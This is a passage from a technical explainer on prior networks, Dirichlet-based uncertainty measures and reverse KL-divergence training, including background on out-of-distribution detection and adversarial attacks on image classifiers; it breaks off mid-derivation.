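# Prior networks and reverse KL-divergence training for uncertainty estimation and adversarial robustness

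## Class probabilities, Dirichlet distributions and adversarial inputs

A prior network is a neural classifier that outputs a probability distribution over possible class probabilities, whereas an ordinary classifier outputs a single set of them. An ordinary classifier can give the same output for an input that falls between classes and an input unlike anything in the training data. Malinin and Gales introduced prior networks in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (2018) to tell these two cases apart. In *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019), they replaced the loss function (the quantity that training minimises) and used the new one to train networks against adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause errors.

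### Softmax outputs

A classifier with K classes first computes K real numbers, one per class, which practitioners call logits. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by raising e to each logit and dividing by the total:

P(class c) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for a single example is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label.

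Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, warned against reading the largest probability as the network's confidence, since a network can extrapolate to a point far from its training data and give some class a probability close to 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, gave random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found that its top class received an average probability of 91%. Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, give the milder example of a bird shown to a network trained on cats and dogs. The output will probably not be 50/50, because the bird's features are likely to fit one class slightly better than the other.

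Suppose a classifier trained on cats and dogs gives each class a probability of 0.5. The photograph may show a cat or a dog too blurred to identify, or it may show a bird. The vector (0.5, 0.5) is the same in both cases, and so is any number computed from it, including its entropy, the standard measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability (here ln 2, or about 0.69). The difference matters when deciding what to do next, because collecting training images of birds could help with the unfamiliar input, whereas collecting more blurred photographs of cats and dogs would not make the next one any clearer.

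### Data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty

Data uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty, comes from overlapping classes and noisy labels, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. Knowledge uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from the model's unfamiliarity with the input. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin flip and a Swahili word. Nobody can predict the flip of a fair coin with better than even odds. A person who speaks no Swahili would also give even odds on whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but could remove that uncertainty by looking the word up in a dictionary.

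The distinction between the two is less firm than the example suggests. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that data uncertainty is "irreducible" only for a fixed problem. Adding a second measurement may completely separate two classes that overlap on the first, which removes the data uncertainty. Terminology also varies. Many authors reserve "epistemic" for uncertainty about the network's weights, which shrinks as the training set grows. In 2018 Malinin and Gales called that "model uncertainty" and put uncertainty from a mismatch between training and test data in a separate category, "distributional uncertainty". Their 2019 paper calls the latter kind "knowledge uncertainty" and gives "epistemic" and "distributional" as other names for it. *Position* (2026) reports that researchers still define epistemic uncertainty in widely different ways, and that a growing number of studies question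 whether the two-way split is coherent.

### Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

The usual way to estimate knowledge uncertainty is to obtain several predictions for the same input and measure how much they disagree. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) trains the same architecture several times, five by default, and averages the resulting probabilities. Each network starts from different random weights and sees the data in a different order. The hope is that the networks will agree where the training data determine the answer and disagree elsewhere.

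Mutual information measures the disagreement as the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If four networks all output (0.5, 0.5), the averaged prediction and each individual prediction have an entropy of 0.69, so the mutual information is zero. The predictions all indicate that the classes overlap. If two of the networks instead output (0.99, 0.01) and the other two (0.01, 0.99), the average is still (0.5, 0.5), with entropy 0.69, but each individual prediction has an entropy of only 0.06. The mutual information is then about 0.64 because the individual predictions are confident but conflicting.

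Monte Carlo dropout gets several predictions from one network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. Gal and Ghahramani leave it running at prediction time, pass the same input through the network T times, and use the mean and spread of the T outputs. They showed that this approximates Bayesian inference, which keeps a distribution over the network's weights instead of a single best setting.

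Both methods use more computing resources than an ordinary classifier. An ensemble of five needs five training runs, memory for five networks and five forward passes per input. Monte Carlo dropout needs one training run but still T passes, although these can run in parallel. Malinin and Gales (2018) also objected that the right pattern of disagreement is hard to guarantee in a network with tens of millions of weights. The members of an ensemble may agree on an input that none of them has any basis for classifying.

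### The simplex and the Dirichlet distribution

The simplex is the set of probability vectors over K classes. For three classes it is a triangle. Each corner represents certainty in one class, the centre is the vector (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and every other point is a mixture. An ensemble's predictions for one input are a few points on this triangle, which can be treated as samples from a distribution over it. A prior network outputs the parameters of such a distribution in one forward pass.

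The distribution is usually a Dirichlet. It has K positive parameters α_1, …, α_K, the concentration parameters, and its density at a probability vector π is

p(π; α) = Γ(α_0) / (Γ(α_1) × … × Γ(α_K)) × π_1^(α_1 − 1) × … × π_K^(α_K − 1)

where α_0 is the sum of the concentration parameters and Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The fraction in front only makes the density integrate to one. The mean probability of class c is α_c / α_0. The sum α_0 is the precision: doubling every concentration parameter leaves the mean where it was and draws the distribution more tightly around it.

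With parameters (101, 1, 1), the density is proportial to π_1^100, so almost all of the probability mass is near the first corner of the triangle. The mean is about (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and the precision is 103. This is the desired output for a clear picture of the first class.

The parameters (34, 34, 34) have nearly the same precision, 102, but the density is now concentrated around the centre. Each class has a mean probability of 1/3, with a standard deviation of about 0.05, so every plausible probability vector is close to uniform. This represents data uncertainty, in which the input is familiar but lies in a region where the classes overlap.

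With (1, 1, 1), all the exponents are zero and the density is flat, so a vector in a corner is as likely as one in the centre. The mean is again (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), but the precision is only 3 and the standard deviation of each class probability is about 0.24. Malinin and Gales proposed this as the right output for an unfamiliar input. A softmax classifier outputs only the mean, so it would give the same answer here as for (34, 34, 34).

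### KL divergence

To train a network to output a particular Dirichlet, one needs a measure of how far its current output is from the desired one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the common choice. For two discrete distributions p and q,

KL[p || q] = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

and for densities an integral replaces the sum. The value is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because the order matters. Let p = (0.5, 0.5) and q = (0.9, 0.1). Then

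KL[p || q] = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51

KL[q || p] = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37

KL-divergence weights differences between the two distributions by the probabilities in the first, so differences count most where the first distribution has most of its probability. The gap between the two directions can be much larger than this. If q moves to (1, 0), KL[p || q] becomes infinite because q gives zero probability to an outcome that has probability 1/2 under p, while KL[q || p] rises only to ln 2, about 0.69.

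When p is a fixed target and q is the model under training, KL[p || q] is the forward KL and KL[q || p] is the reverse KL. The forward KL is zero-avoiding. It very heavily penalises the model for having almost no probability where the target has some, so the model spreads out to cover the whole target. The reverse KL heavily penalises the model for placing probability where the target has none, as *An Introduction to Variational Inference* (2021) explains. It penalises leaving out part of the target comparatively little, so it tends to be mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak of the distribution.

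*Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) works through a standard example of fitting one Gaussian to a target with two peaks. If the target has equal peaks at −3 and 3, each with variance 1, minimizing the forward KL gives a Gaussian with the target's overall mean of 0 and variance of 10, so its density is highest midway between the peaks. Minimizing the reverse KL gives a Gaussian over one of the peaks, with roughly that peak's variance, and misses the other. The results differ only because one Gaussian cannot match two peaks; a model flexible enough to match the target exactly would bring both divergences to zero. A single Dirichlet is also a restricted family, so the direction of the divergence matters when training a prior network.

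### Scoring the detection of unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source than the training data, such as a house number shown to a classifier of animals. An OOD detector gives each input a score and compares the score with a threshold to decide whether to flag the input. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest version, which flags inputs whose largest softmax probability is low. They also described two measures of detection performance that do not depend on the choice of threshold.

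The first is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positives (here, OOD inputs) that the detector flags against the share of negatives it wrongly flags, as the threshold varies. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, so it is 50% for random scores and 100% for perfect separation.

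The AUC-PR, also written AUPR, is the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall is the share of positives that are flagged, and precision is the share of flagged inputs that are positives. This precision is unrelated to the precision of a Dirichlet. The chance value is the proportion of positives in the test set, so an AUC-PR is hard to interpret without it. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, the largest softmax probability detected a digit classifier's mistakes with an AUC-PR of 48%, where chance was 1.7% because only that share of the test images were mistakes. The same score detected photographs of scenes shown to a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, with an AUC-PR of 97%, where chance was 67%. The AUROCs for the two tasks were nearly equal, at 97% and 95% respectively.

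The digit classifier that averaged 91% confidence on noise still had an AUROC of 90% at telling noise from digits, because it mostly gave real digits even higher confidence. A softmax probability can therefore be badly wrong as a measure of confidence and still be useful for ranking inputs.

### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is a natural input plus a small perturbation that someone has chosen to make the classifier err. Researchers usually limit its size with an L-infinity bound, under which no single pixel may change by more than a fixed amount ε. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a cheap way to find such perturbations, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

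x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇_x L)

L is the classifier's loss on the correct label, and its gradient with respect to the input shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel raises the loss. FGSM changes every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. Changing one pixel has little effect, but the effects add up over hundreds or thousands of pixels. With ε = 0.25 and pixel values from 0 to 1, the attack caused one digit classifier to misclassify 89.4% of test images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

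Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps instead of one. It recomputes the gradient before each step, and if a step takes the image outside the permitted region around the original, it moves the image back inside. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from many random starting points and found that it kept reaching similar loss values. They took this as evidence that an attacker who uses only gradients is unlikely to do much better.

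Adversarial training adds adversarial inputs, with their correct labels, to the training data. Mądry and colleagues describe it as a min-max problem in which an inner step finds the perturbation that raises the loss most and an outer step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed input. Goodfellow and colleagues, training with FGSM, cut their classifier's error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, although its remaining mistakes still had an average confidence of 81.4%. On the harder CIFAR-10 images, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks. The US standards institute NIST (2025) counts adversarial training among the few defences that have held up, but notes that it takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.

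The value of testing a defence depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights. An adaptive attack also takes account of the defence. For example, a system might reject any input with a high uncertainty score. Ordinary PGD tries only to change the predicted class, so the altered image may well have a high score and be rejected. An adaptive attacker adds the uncertainty score to the objective and searches for an image that changes the class while keeping the score low. NIST describes many published defences that did well against weak attacks but later failed against stronger ones, and cites one study that defeated 13 of them with adaptive attacks.

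## What a prior network outputs and how it was first trained

The 2018 model starts from the formula that ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout approximate. In a Bayesian treatment, the probability of class c for a new input x is an average over every possible setting of the network's weights θ, which gives more weight to the settings that are more plausible given the training data D:

P(c | x, D) = ∫ P(c | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

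The factor P(c | x, θ) represents data uncertainty, and p(θ | D) represents uncertainty about the weights. No separate factor represents how unfamiliar the input is, so unfamiliarity shows up only if plausible weight settings give different predictions for x.

### A third level of uncertainty

Malinin and Gales inserted a distribution over probability vectors π between the two factors:

P(c | x, D) = ∫∫ P(c | π) p(π | x, θ) p(θ | D) dπ dθ

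Here P(c | π) is π_c, the entry of π for class c, and it represents data uncertainty. The middle factor, p(π | x, θ), is the distribution over the simplex that a network with weights θ outputs for x. Its spread is the distributional uncertainty. The last factor again represents uncertainty about the weights, or model uncertainty.

The order of integration matters for what one can learn from this formula. Integrating over π first gives back the ordinary Bayesian average and loses the spread. Integrating over θ first leaves p(π | x, D), the distribution from which an ensemble's predictions are, in effect, samples. Nobody can compute that integral exactly for a real network, so Malinin and Gales replaced p(θ | D) with a point estimate, which puts all the probability on one trained set of weights θ̂:

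p(π | x, D) ≈ p(π | x, θ̂)

Malinin and Gales assumed that a single set of weights would be enough, given sufficient data and suitable regularisation. This assumption reduces computation but removes model uncertainty from the formula. A reviewer of their NeurIPS submission objected that it eliminates the hierarchy the paper has just introduced and leaves very little that is Bayesian. Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021), in *Prior and Posterior Networks*, a survey of such methods, likewise note that a point estimate rules out measuring epistemic uncertainty through the weights. Users have to measure this uncertainty from the shape of the Dirichlet instead.

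In a prior network, the spread of p(π | x, D) depends on what the loss function trains the network to output, whereas in a full Bayesian calculation it would follow from the data and the prior assumptions.

### From logits to concentration parameters

A prior network needs no new architecture. It computes K logits like any other classifier, and exponentiating them gives the concentration parameters, α_c = exp(z_c), which are then always positive. The mean of the Dirichlet is

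α_c / α_0 = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

which is the ordinary softmax. Any softmax classifier can therefore be treated as a Dirichlet model whose users look only at the mean.

In the earlier softmax example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give concentration parameters of about 7.4, 2.7 and 1, with a precision of about 11. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 leave the mean unchanged but multiply every parameter by e^10, which raises the precision to about 245,000 and narrows the Dirichlet from a fairly wide distribution to almost a single point.

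Cross-entropy training cannot distinguish between Dirichlet distributions that differ only in precision. Its loss for an example with label y is −ln(α_y / α_0), and multiplying all the parameters by the same number leaves that ratio unchanged. The final precision therefore depends on the starting weights and the course of training. Malinin's (2019) doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning with application to Spoken Language Assessment*, which develops the model at length, explains that a label is one draw from a distribution over classes and contains no information about how concentrated a distribution over such distributions should be. Whoever trains a prior network has to supply that information through a different loss.

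### Measuring the uncertainty in a Dirichlet

For three classes, the target outputs are (101, 1, 1) for a clear input, (34, 34, 34) for an input where classes overlap, and (1, 1, 1) for an unfamiliar input.

The parameters can also be read as counts. If we start from the flat Dirichlet, Bayes' rule adds 1 to α_c for each observed label of class c. So 100 observations of the first class give (101, 1, 1), and 33 observations of each class give (34, 34, 34). A distribution updated on data is a posterior, and Malinin concedes in a footnote that "Posterior Network" would have been a more appropriate name.

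To act on the output, one needs a single number. Malinin and Gales considered several, all of which have exact formulas for a Dirichlet and need no sampling. The entropy of the mean measures total uncertainty:

H = −Σ (α_c / α_0) ln(α_c / α_0)

The average entropy of the probability vectors under the Dirichlet measures the expected data uncertainty:

E = Σ (α_c / α_0) [ψ(α_0 + 1) − ψ(α_c + 1)]

Here ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of ln Γ. For whole numbers, differences between its values are sums of fractions, such as ψ(4) − ψ(2) = 1/2 + 1/3. The mutual information is what remains of the total:

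MI = H − E

It has the same form as the measure of disagreement in an ensemble, with an average over the whole Dirichlet in place of an average over five or ten networks. Differential entropy measures how spread out the density itself is:

DE = Σ ln Γ(α_c) − ln Γ(α_0) − Σ (α_c − 1) [ψ(α_c) − ψ(α_0)]

For the flat Dirichlet with three classes, the mean is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so H = ln 3 ≈ 1.099. E is 1/2 + 1/3 ≈ 0.833, which leaves a mutual information of 0.265. In the differential entropy every term vanishes except −ln Γ(3), which is −ln 2, or about −0.69. The same formulas give the following values for the three outputs:

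| Concentration parameters | Largest mean probability | Entropy of the mean | Expected data uncertainty | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (101, 1, 1) | 0.98 | 0.109 | 0.101 | 0.008 | −7.27 |
| (34, 34, 34) | 0.33 | 1.099 | 1.089 | 0.010 | −3.45 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.33 | 1.099 | 0.833 | 0.265 | −0.69 |

The largest probability and the entropy of the mean separate the clear input from the other two, but each gives the overlapping and unfamiliar inputs the same score. They are suited to predicting whether the classifier will make a mistake, since a mistake is likely on both of those inputs.

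Mutual information separates the flat Dirichlet from the two sharp ones, which get almost the same score. A detector of unfamiliar inputs needs this property, because its score should not depend on whether a familiar input is clear or ambiguous. Malinin also derived a simpler measure with this property, the average KL divergence between two probability vectors drawn independently from the Dirichlet. It equals (K − 1) / α_0, so it depends only on the precision.

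One weakness of mutual information, though, is that it is not highest for the flat distribution. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) show this with two classes in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. A uniform distribution over all possible probabilities, which usually represents complete ignorance, has a mutual information of only 0.19. A distribution that puts half its weight on certainty in one class and half on certainty in the other has 0.69, although it rules out every intermediate probability. They also question whether E measures data uncertainty when the Dirichlet is wide. For the flat three-class Dirichlet, E is 0.833, but without any knowledge of the input, one could only conclude that the true value lies between 0 and 1.099. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) cites this challenge but still describes the entropy-based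 split as arguably the most common approach.

Differential entropy is highest for the flat Dirichlet, and its values for the three outputs in the table are well separated. However, it depends on the position of the Dirichlet as well as its precision. The parameters (11, 1, 1), which correspond to ten observations of the first class, give a differential entropy of −3.14. That is close to the −3.45 of (34, 34, 34), although the first output means that the class is probably the first one, on little evidence, and the second means an even split, on a lot of evidence. Mutual information does distinguish them, with values of 0.065 and 0.010. The scale of differential entropy also changes with the number of classes. The flat Dirichlet over ten classes has a value of −12.8, so a threshold chosen for one classifier can't be reused for another with more classes.

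### The first training loss

Malinin and Gales adapted their training method from earlier work, including *Incorporating uncertainty into deep learning for spoken language assessment*, a 2017 paper they wrote with two colleagues. It concerned the automatic grading of spoken English, where the system needs a way to pass candidates who match the training data poorly to a human grader. The four researchers trained a network to produce a sharp distribution on ordinary data and a flat one on data from elsewhere. Those distributions were Gaussians over the grade, and the 2018 paper applied the idea to Dirichlet distributions over class probabilities.

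The loss is a sum of two forward KL divergences:

L(θ) = E_in [ KL( target for the label || Dirichlet output for x ) ] + E_out [ KL( flat Dirichlet || Dirichlet output for x ) ]

E_in is an average over the labelled training data and E_out an average over OOD inputs. Malinin and Gales gave the two terms equal weight. The KL divergence between two Dirichlets with parameters β and α has an exact formula, so training requires no sampling either:

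KL[β || α] = ln Γ(β_0) − ln Γ(α_0) + Σ [ln Γ(α_c) − ln Γ(β_c)] + Σ (β_c − α_c) [ψ(β_c) − ψ(β_0)]

In the OOD target, every parameter equals 1. Malinin and Gales chose it by the principle of insufficient reason, under which all probability vectors should be equally likely when there are no grounds for preferring any of them.

For labelled data, the designer sets the target Dirichlet's precision by hand and bases its mean on the label. Malinin and Gales first smoothed the mean, giving each wrong class a small probability ε and the correct class 1 − (K − 1)ε, where K is the number of classes. Without smoothing, the wrong classes would have parameters of 0, which a Dirichlet cannot have, and a target close to that limit is almost a single spike, which makes the loss hard to minimise. With three classes, a target precision of 100 and ε = 0.01, the target for the first class is (98, 1, 1). In 2019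 they wrote the target more simply, with a parameter of β + 1 for the correct class and 1 for every other class, so β = 100 gives (101, 1, 1).

The forward KL penalises a confident output on OOD training data much more than a flat output on a labelled example. If the network outputs a flat Dirichlet for a labelled example whose target is (101, 1, 1), the loss is about 6.6. If it outputs (101, 1, 1) for an OOD input whose target is flat, the loss is about 141. The second loss is so large because the flat target covers the whole triangle, and the sharp output has almost no density over most of it.

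For the harder image sets, Malinin and Gales also added ordinary cross-entropy on the labelled data as an auxiliary loss. Its weight was 1 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street) and 0 for MNIST (handwritten digits). In 2019 they acknowledged that the forward KL required an auxiliary loss like this to give competitive accuracy. The target precision was 1,000 for MNIST and SVHN and 100 for CIFAR-10.

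### Where the unfamiliar examples came from

The second term of the loss requires samples of inputs unlike the training data, and by definition nobody has a representative set of those, so Malinin and Gales used substitutes. For MNIST they generated artificial images with factor analysis, a linear model that turns 50 random numbers into a picture. They increased the variance of these numbers so that the pictures would fall near the edge of the region occupied by real digits. For SVHN they used images from CIFAR-10, and for CIFAR-10 they used images from CIFAR-100, which has a similar style but 100 different classes.

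The choice of substitute partly determines which inputs the detector learns to flag as unfamiliar. One NeurIPS reviewer observed that the definition of "unfamiliar" depends on the application. In speech recognition, an unfamiliar input could be another language, an unknown word or a new kind of background noise, and a detector may do well on one and badly on another. Malinin and Gales left synthesizing suitable examples for complex data to later work.

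Some independent evidence suggests that the OOD term affects what the precision measures. In *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (2023) compared prior networks with evidential deep learning. Here the term means a specific 2018 method that also outputs a Dirichlet but trains only on labelled data, with a penalty for evidence in favour of wrong classes instead of an OOD term. Davies and colleagues found that this method's precision varied with the input's true class, in some cases so strongly that one could guess the class from the precision alone. The network gave low precision to classes it often confused, so its precision mixed data uncertainty with knowledge uncertainty. The effect was weak or absent in prior networks, and the researchers attribute the difference to the OOD examples.

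A Dirichlet network can also give a flat output without training on OOD examples. Ulmer and colleagues trained the 2018 evidential method on measurements of three species of iris and tested it on a point roughly equidistant from all three groups. The trained network gave an almost flat Dirichlet, while 50 ensemble members and 50 dropout predictions leaned towards two of the species. This result covers only one point in a two-dimensional data set, and Ulmer and colleagues also warn that ordinary training does not push a Dirichlet network towards the idealised shapes.

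### Synthetic data with and without overlap

Malinin and Gales first tested the model on points in a plane, drawn from three Gaussian classes whose centres were equally far apart. The classes hardly overlapped when their standard deviation was 1 and overlapped heavily when it was 4. Malinin reports that the average entropy of the true class probabilities was 0.002 in the first case and 0.706 in the second, where the maximum possible is 1.099. The network had a single hidden layer of 50 units.

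When the classes did not overlap, the entropy of the mean and the differential entropy were both low where there were training data and high elsewhere. When the classes overlapped, the entropy of the mean was high both between the classes and far from the data, so it did not separate ambiguous points from unfamiliar ones. The differential entropy stayed low over the whole training region and rose outside it.

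The experiment shows that a prior network can make the distinction it was designed to make, but it provides little evidence about harder problems, because two-dimensional training data is easy to surround with OOD examples and a set of photographs can't be surrounded in the same way. A NeurIPS reviewer also complained that the toy task had no baseline.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

The main experiments compared three models: a plain network, the same network with Monte Carlo dropout, and a prior network. The CIFAR-10 models had to separate CIFAR-10 test images from three other sets. These were SVHN, the scene photographs of LSUN, and TinyImageNet, which like CIFAR-10 shows everyday objects and is therefore the closest of the three. Reviewers had seen only the synthetic and MNIST results, and one had asked for CIFAR-10. The AUROCs were as follows:

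| Model and measure | SVHN | LSUN | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, entropy | 90.8 | 91.4 | 88.7 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, entropy | 90.6 | 90.9 | 89.2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, mutual information | 83.7 | 89.3 | 86.9 |
| Prior network, entropy | 98.2 | 94.4 | 94.3 |
| Prior network, mutual information | 98.2 | 94.4 | 94.3 |
| Prior network, differential entropy | 98.5 | 94.6 | 94.6 |

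The prior network did better than both alternatives on all three sets. Mutual information from dropout, the measure that in theory isolates unfamiliarity, did worse than plain entropy on each of them.

In the bottom half of the table, the prior network's entropy, which depends only on the softmax mean, scored within 0.3 points of its differential entropy throughout, so nearly all the gain was available without using the spread of the Dirichlet. Unlike the other two models, the prior network was trained on 50,000 CIFAR-100 images labelled, in effect, "unfamiliar". It also trained for 100 passes through the data, against 45 for the plain network. A fairer comparison would have been with a plain classifier trained to output equal probabilities on the same CIFAR-100 images. This method already existed in 2018, but the image experiments did not include it. The tables also give single figures with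 no error bars.

Malinin and Gales noticed that the measures hardly differed. They attributed this to the very low data uncertainty in CIFAR-10 and MNIST. If few familiar images are ambiguous, high entropy nearly always means that the image is unfamiliar, so the Dirichlet adds little information.

The MNIST results support the same conclusion. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, the prior network scored 100.0 by both entropy and differential entropy, but the plain network already scored 98.8, so there was little room to improve. A harder test used Semeion, another set of handwritten digits, which differs from MNIST mainly in lacking a margin around the digit. The prior network scored 99.7 on this test, compared with 92.9 for the plain network and 95.4 for dropout. Whether a system should reject such digits is debatable, since they belong to the same ten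 classes.

The prior network had a slightly higher classification error rate than the plain network, at 8.5% against 8.0% on CIFAR-10 and 0.6% against 0.4% on MNIST. When the largest class probability was used to predict which CIFAR-10 answers were wrong, the prior network had a higher AUC-PR (52.7% against 48.7%) but a lower AUROC (92.2% against 92.4%). Some of the AUC-PR gain comes from the extra mistakes, because the AUC-PR expected by chance rises with the error rate. Differential entropy was the weakest of the prior network's measures for this task, with an AUC-PR of 45.5%.

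### Noisy digits

To create a case where the spread should matter, Malinin and Gales added strong random noise to the MNIST inputs during both training and testing. The noise had a standard deviation of 3, on images whose pixel values ran from −1 to 1. Many digits became illegible, so data uncertainty was high, and the task was again to detect Omniglot characters. The AUROCs changed as follows:

| Model and measure | Without noise | With noise |
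|---|---|---|
| Plain network, entropy | 98.8 | 58.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, mutual information | 99.3 | 79.1 |
| Prior network, entropy | 100.0 | 51.8 |
| Prior network, mutual information | 99.5 | 22.3 |
| Prior network, differential entropy | 100.0 | 99.8 |

Performance using entropy fell almost to chance, as expected when familiar inputs are also ambiguous, while performance using differential entropy barely changed. This is the paper's strongest evidence for the value of the Dirichlet itself, because the full distribution remained useful for the task even though the same network's mean was nearly useless.

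The score of 22.3 for mutual information is harder to reconcile with the theory. It is far below chance because the noisy digit had higher mutual information than the Omniglot character in about 78% of pairs. A network that gave the intended outputs could not have produced this ranking, because a sharp Dirichlet in the middle of the simplex has much lower mutual information than a flat one.

Concentration parameters below 1 would explain the reversal. With parameters (0.3, 0.3, 0.3), the density is concentrated at the corners and edges of the triangle and is lowest in the middle. The mutual information is 0.57, more than twice that of the flat Dirichlet, while the differential entropy is −2.5, well below the flat value of −0.7. If the noisy digits received outputs of this kind and the Omniglot characters received nearly flat ones, mutual information would rank them in the wrong order and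 differential entropy in the right order. In 2019 Malinin and Gales found the same reversal of mutual information on the overlapping synthetic classes and traced it to the forward KL. The 99.8 is good evidence that the network's outputs for the two kinds of input differed, but probably not in the way its designers intended.

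## Why reverse KL divergence is used as the training loss

In 2019 Malinin and Gales argued that training with the forward KL gives a prior network the wrong spread when classes overlap, and that swapping the two arguments of the divergence corrects this. They reasoned that a training set contains single labels instead of target Dirichlets, and that the two directions of the divergence average conflicting labels differently.

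### One label per input

Ideally, every training input would come with the parameters of the Dirichlet that the network should output for it. Real data sets provide only a class label. An ordinary classifier can manage with that. Suppose it sees many nearly identical images, and a share p_c of them has the label c. Its average cross-entropy loss on these images is

−Σ p_c ln π̂_c

where π̂_c is the probability it gives to class c. This loss is lowest when π̂_c = p_c for every class, so the classifier can learn that an input is a toss-up between two classes even though each label names only one.

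A prior network needs a target Dirichlet for each labelled example. The 2019 targets have a parameter of β + 1 for the labelled class and 1 for every other class. With three classes and β = 100, the target is (101, 1, 1) for the first class and (1, 101, 1) for the second, each a sharp peak in a corner of the simplex. Where these two classes overlap completely, the right output is a sharp peak midway between their corners, such as (51, 51, 1), but no example has such a target. The network can learn this output only if the average loss over the corner targets is lowest for that output.

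### Forward KL averages the densities

Let D_c be the target density for class c, and let q be the density that the network outputs for a given input. With the forward KL, the average loss over the labels is

Σ p_c KL[D_c || q] = Σ p_c ∫ D_c ln D_c dπ − ∫ (Σ p_c D_c) ln q dπ

Only the last term depends on the network, and the targets enter it only through their weighted sum, M = Σ p_c D_c. The loss can therefore be rewritten as

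Σ p_c KL[D_c || q] = KL[M || q] + constant

M is an arithmetic mixture of Dirichlets. If one class is nearly certain, M has only one significant peak, and a Dirichlet can fit it well. If several classes are plausible, M has a peak in each of their corners and almost no density in between, a shape that no single Dirichlet has. Because the forward KL is zero-avoiding, the best-fitting Dirichlet must have a low precision so that it spreads out to cover every peak.

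### Reverse KL averages the logarithms

With the reverse KL, the average loss is

Σ p_c KL[q || D_c] = ∫ q ln q dπ − ∫ q (Σ p_c ln D_c) dπ

The weighted sum now applies to the logarithms of the target densities. If β_k^(c) is the parameter for class k in the target for class c, then ln D_c equals Σ (β_k^(c) − 1) ln π_k plus a constant, where the sum runs over k. Averaging over the labels gives

Σ p_c ln D_c = Σ (β̄_k − 1) ln π_k + constant, with β̄_k = Σ p_c β_k^(c)

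Apart from the constant, the right-hand side is the log-density of another Dirichlet, whose concentration parameters are the averages of the target parameters. So

Σ p_c KL[q || D_c] = KL[q || Dir(β̄)] + constant

Averaging logarithms is the same as taking a weighted geometric mean, so Malinin and Gales call the combined target a geometric mixture. One NeurIPS reviewer noticed that their derivation omits a normalising constant at this step, but agreed that the argument holds without it. For the 2019 targets, the averaged parameters are β̄_k = 1 + βp_k. The combined target is always a single Dirichlet, so a prior network can match it exactly.

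The reverse KL also has an exact formula. The logarithm of the ratio of two Dirichlet densities is a weighted sum of the ln π_c plus a constant, and the average of ln π_c under a Dirichlet with parameters α is ψ(α_c) − ψ(α_0). Substituting this average, as Ulmer and colleagues do in their derivation, gives

KL[α || β] = ln Γ(α_0) − ln Γ(β_0) + Σ [ln Γ(β_c) − ln Γ(α_c)] + Σ (α_c − β_c) [ψ(α_c) − ψ(α_0)]

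The reverse KL loss is the 2018 formula with α and β swapped, so it needs no sampling and only a small change to the code.

The same reasoning applies to other distributions whose log-densities add up in this way. In *Regression Prior Networks*, Malinin, Chervontsev and colleagues (2020) applied it to networks that predict a number instead of a class. Each training input has one observed number, with no indication of how much such numbers vary. They showed that the network still learns the right amount of noise on average with the reverse KL, but not with the forward KL.

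### An input with two equally likely classes

For example, there might be three classes, β = 100 and an input whose true class probabilities are (0.5, 0.5, 0). The best output under the reverse KL is then the average of (101, 1, 1) and (1, 101, 1), which is (51, 51, 1). Its precision is 103 and its mean is about (0.495, 0.495, 0.010).

For the forward KL, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives one condition for each class:

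ψ(α_c) − ψ(α_0) = Σ p_k [ψ(β_c^(k)) − ψ(β_0)]

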